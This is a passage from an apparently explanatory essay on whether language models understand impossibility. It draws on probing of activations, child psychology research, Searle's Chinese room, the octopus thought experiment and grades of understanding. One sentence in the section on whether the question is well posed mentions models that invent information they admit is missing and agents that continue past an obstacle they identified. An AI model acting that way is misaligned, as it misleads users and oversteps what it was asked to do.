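A harder test of understanding is whether someone can work out the consequences of a change. A freezer moves heat out of its cabinet and into the kitchen. If it ran backwards, it would move heat from the kitchen into the cabinet, cooling the kitchen and melting any ice cream beside the cake tin. An ordinary freezer running backwards probably still wouldn't bake the cake, but the reason would be too little heat, not heat flowing the wrong way. A person who understands the example can work this out without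 having heard of such a machine.

Current chat assistants would very probably answer all of these questions correctly, but their answers don't show whether the signal that a probe finds helps produce them. To find out, researchers could place each change before the same sentence, "Someone baked a cake inside it", and measure the projection at the full stop. A signal that tracks impossibility should fall when the freezer heats up, rise when the oven freezes, and stay high for the red freezer and the unplugged one. The existing vectors come from isolated sentences, so nobody knows whether they would behave this way. The claim that models have "something like an understanding" therefore rests on verdicts, without any test of the reasons behind them.

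### What psychologists ask of children

Psychologists have a similar problem with children, who may reject an impossible event for a poor reason. Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged four to eight, and 16 adults, whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. Children of every age rejected the events that adults thought impossible, which by itself looks like a good grasp of impossibility. But they also often rejected events that adults thought merely improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. A child who says "no" to everything strange will be right about walking through a wall without having the idea of impossibility. In three further experiments that put the question differently, preschoolers still tended to call improbable events impossible.

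Shtulman and Carey also asked participants to explain their verdicts. A child who points to a fact that would prevent the event, such as that walls are solid, gives better evidence that the verdict is well founded than a child who repeats that it couldn't happen. The explanations also helped show how children reached their verdicts. An adult who thinks an alligator under the bed unlikely can still imagine how it might have got there, perhaps by escaping from a zoo. Shtulman and Carey concluded that young children try to imagine circumstances in which an event could happen and, when they can't, take this as evidence that there are none.

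Psychologists say a child understands impossibility when the child distinguishes it from improbability, does so however they phrase the question, and can explain what makes an event impossible. The modal difference vectors in larger models partly meet the first condition. An explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a four-year-old, because the model may be reciting it. A poor explanation is only weak evidence of ignorance in a child, who may know why an event is impossible but lack the words to say so. A model that writes fluently is less likely to lack the words, so its poor explanations are stronger evidence.

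Researchers could also have models rank impossible events by difficulty, without asking for explanations. In research that Lepori and colleagues describe, people judged that a magic spell to conjure a frog out of nothing would be harder than one to teleport a frog. Both are impossible, so the difference has to come from how badly each spell breaks the rules people expect objects to follow. Researchers could give models the same task with new spells, such as one that bakes a cake in a freezer by heating the air around it and one that bakes it without any heat. A model that only recognised "impossible" as a category would have no basis for ranking them, although it might be able to guess from fantasy fiction in its training data.

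### The case that text is not enough

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that a model understands impossibility even if it passed every one of these tests. The best-known argument for this position is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. Native speakers find the replies perfect, but the person understands neither the questions nor the replies. Searle concludes that following formal rules is never sufficient for understanding. The rulebook could cover the red freezer, the heated one and the chilled kitchen, so on this view answering the freezer questions correctly doesn't count as understanding.

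The usual reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, not the person, who is only a part of it. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give our intuition about the person. The story also leaves out what the rules are like, which may matter, though Searle would say it doesn't. The rules could be a gigantic list of questions and answers, like Ned Block's imaginary machine, Blockhead. Or they could be a procedure for tracking the temperature inside the freezer and working out what happens to the batter. Those who find the second room a better candidate for understanding have a reason to study a model's activations, which can help show which kind of rules the model follows.

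Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in 2020, about what a system can learn. They take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, so a system trained only on the form of language has access to only one side of that relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually takes one person's place. It can manage small talk. But when the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't tell which suggestions would work, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

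This argument is strongest for impossibility. People learn what solid objects can't do by leaning on walls and dropping cups. Text is a poor substitute, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. As Lepori and colleagues note, text from the internet also overrepresents unlikely events and includes many pages about fictional universes. A system that learned only from text would have to work out that people can't walk through walls, even though that text often describes ghosts doing so.

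The argument has two good replies. First, many current models also learn from images and get results back from the tools they use, so the argument doesn't apply to them in its original form, though their contact with the world is still much thinner than a child's. Second, Herrmann and Levinstein object to the related claim that a system trained to predict sequences can't know anything. A training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it produced people who are often right about things. A model might likewise learn what walls do because that helps it predict text, including text about ghosts.

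### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question the assumption that meaning depends on contact with things. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. Few people have perceived a quark, justice, or a prime number, yet these words mean something to us because of how they connect to others, and text is full of such connections.

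This argument, too, is stronger for impossibility, because nobody has ever perceived an impossible event. We learn that perpetual motion machines can't work, or that there is no largest prime, mostly from what other people say and from reasoning. If the concept has a role, it is roughly that what is impossible hasn't happened and won't, no method will bring it about, trying is pointless, and it can still occur in a story. On this view, a system whose internal states were related in these ways would have much of the concept, even if it had never physically interacted with the world.

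Nobody can therefore decide the question from a model's design, training data or objective. Piantadosi and Hill argue that we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This makes research on activations central, but a single probe establishes little because it only measures whether one state correlates with a label. The state's role consists of its connections to other states, such as those for "hasn't happened" and "not worth trying", and finding these connections requires interventions and tests of consequences.

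Critics reply that roles inside a system can't fully explain the meaning of words about the physical world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism, the view that an expression's meaning comes from its part in reasoning, needs some steps from perception to language, such as seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat", and from language to action. Harding adds that an account based on roles has to include reference separately, or let the roles extend beyond the model, to cover the world as well as the text.

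One proposal is that the missing link comes from the community of speakers. We can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having encountered either, because we inherit the words from people who stand in the right relation to the things named. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference similarly. If so, a model's "freezer" is about freezers because the people who wrote its training text used the word for them. Understanding would still require more than this inherited subject matter, since the model must also be able to say what happens to a cake in a freezer.

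### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz set aside the yes-or-no question and distinguish three grades, each with its own signs in a model's workings.

*Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that unites the different appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. An impossibility direction would likewise need to respond to different kinds of impossibility, be specific to impossibility, and have a clear causal effect on the model's answers. It partly meets the first requirement, since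 the vectors extend from physical to biological limits. Its specificity is doubtful because the most relevant vector also tracks how much sense a sentence makes, and nobody has shown that it has as clear a causal effect as the bridge feature.

*State-of-the-world understanding* requires a model to connect such features into facts and to update them as things change. In the cake example, the model would have to represent that this particular freezer is now at 180 °C. Othello-GPT does something similar for its board.

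*Principled understanding*, the highest grade, requires a compact mechanism that replaces many separately memorized facts. Its clearest sign comes from grokking, in which a network that memorized its training examples long ago suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly, typically while its internal complexity falls. For impossible events, the equivalent would be one mechanism that compares the heat a process needs with the heat a place supplies, and so handles baking in a freezer, frying an egg on ice and melting wax in a snowdrift. A model without it might store each of these as a separate fact. Nobody seems to have found such a mechanism.

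The strength of this position is that evidence can bear on each grade of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that simple shortcuts survive in a model alongside more principled computation. A model could contain a mechanism for heat and still answer a familiar question about freezers by association. It is therefore useful to ask which mechanism handled a given case, and the answer may differ between the cake and the frying pan. A sceptic can still object that a tidy mechanism for heat no more amounts to understanding than a better-wired thermostat does. Beckmann and Queloz would answer that understanding consists in grasping the connections between cases, which Searle denies.

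### Whether the question is well posed

Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, reviewed the arguments on each side but didn't offer a definition. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they concluded that the field needs to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's understanding may turn out to differ from a person's.

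The strongest version of this view is that "does it understand?" combines several questions whose answers normally agree in people. A person who can explain why a cake won't bake in a freezer will usually also refuse to try it, and can work out what would change if the freezer were heated. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Some models write that information is missing and then invent it, and some agents correctly identify an obstacle and continue anyway. A single yes or no would therefore be misleading. *Understanding Understanding* proposes a framework that varies the questions, acceptable answers and explanations to suit different purposes, so that a claim about understanding always comes with a description of what the system had to do.

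But a question can be precise even if it contains a vague word. For example, experiments can test whether a model's signal for "impossible" changes when the freezer in a scenario heats up, and whether the model's verdict depends on that signal. People who think the general question is confused would run the same experiments as people who think it is merely hard.

### Activations and brain recordings

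A more radical objection is that no study of activations could settle whether a model understands impossibility. The labels come from the researcher, and the decoder's dictum, the assumption that activity represents whatever can be decoded from it, is no safer for models than for brains. Even a complete account of how the activations change would be compatible with Searle's view that the system understands nothing.

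Probing a person's brain wouldn't prove understanding either. Suppose neuroscientists record a woman's brain activity while she listens to sentences about cakes, ovens and freezers, and train a classifier on the recordings that correctly labels every sentence as possible or impossible. This result wouldn't prove that she understands why a cake won't bake in a freezer, but she does understand it. So the lack of such proof in a model's activations isn't, by itself, a reason to deny that the model understands.

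This reply answers an argument against models but gives no positive reason to think they understand. We credit other people with understanding because we talk to them, watch them cook, and know that they have bodies and upbringings like ours, not because of recordings. Herrmann and Levinstein list some of what is missing with a model. It shares no evolutionary history with us, and economists' method of finding out what people believe, offering them money for accurate forecasts, doesn't work on a system that has no use for money.

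In one respect, though, models are easier to study than people. Researchers can read and change any activation, then run the model on the same sentence again without the earlier run affecting the result. Neuroscientists can't remove one direction from a person's brain activity, ask a question, then restore that direction and ask again.

Contrary to the objection, a study can also be informative without settling whether a model understands. If an impossibility signal for baking a cake in a freezer stayed the same when the freezer heated to 180 °C, the signal would not be tracking whether the cake could bake. If a model's verdicts stayed the same after the signal was completely removed, the model would not need the signal to reach them. Searle, Piantadosi and Hill could all accept these findings. They would still disagree about whether the right organization is enough for understanding, and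 even a full recording of a human brain would not resolve that disagreement.
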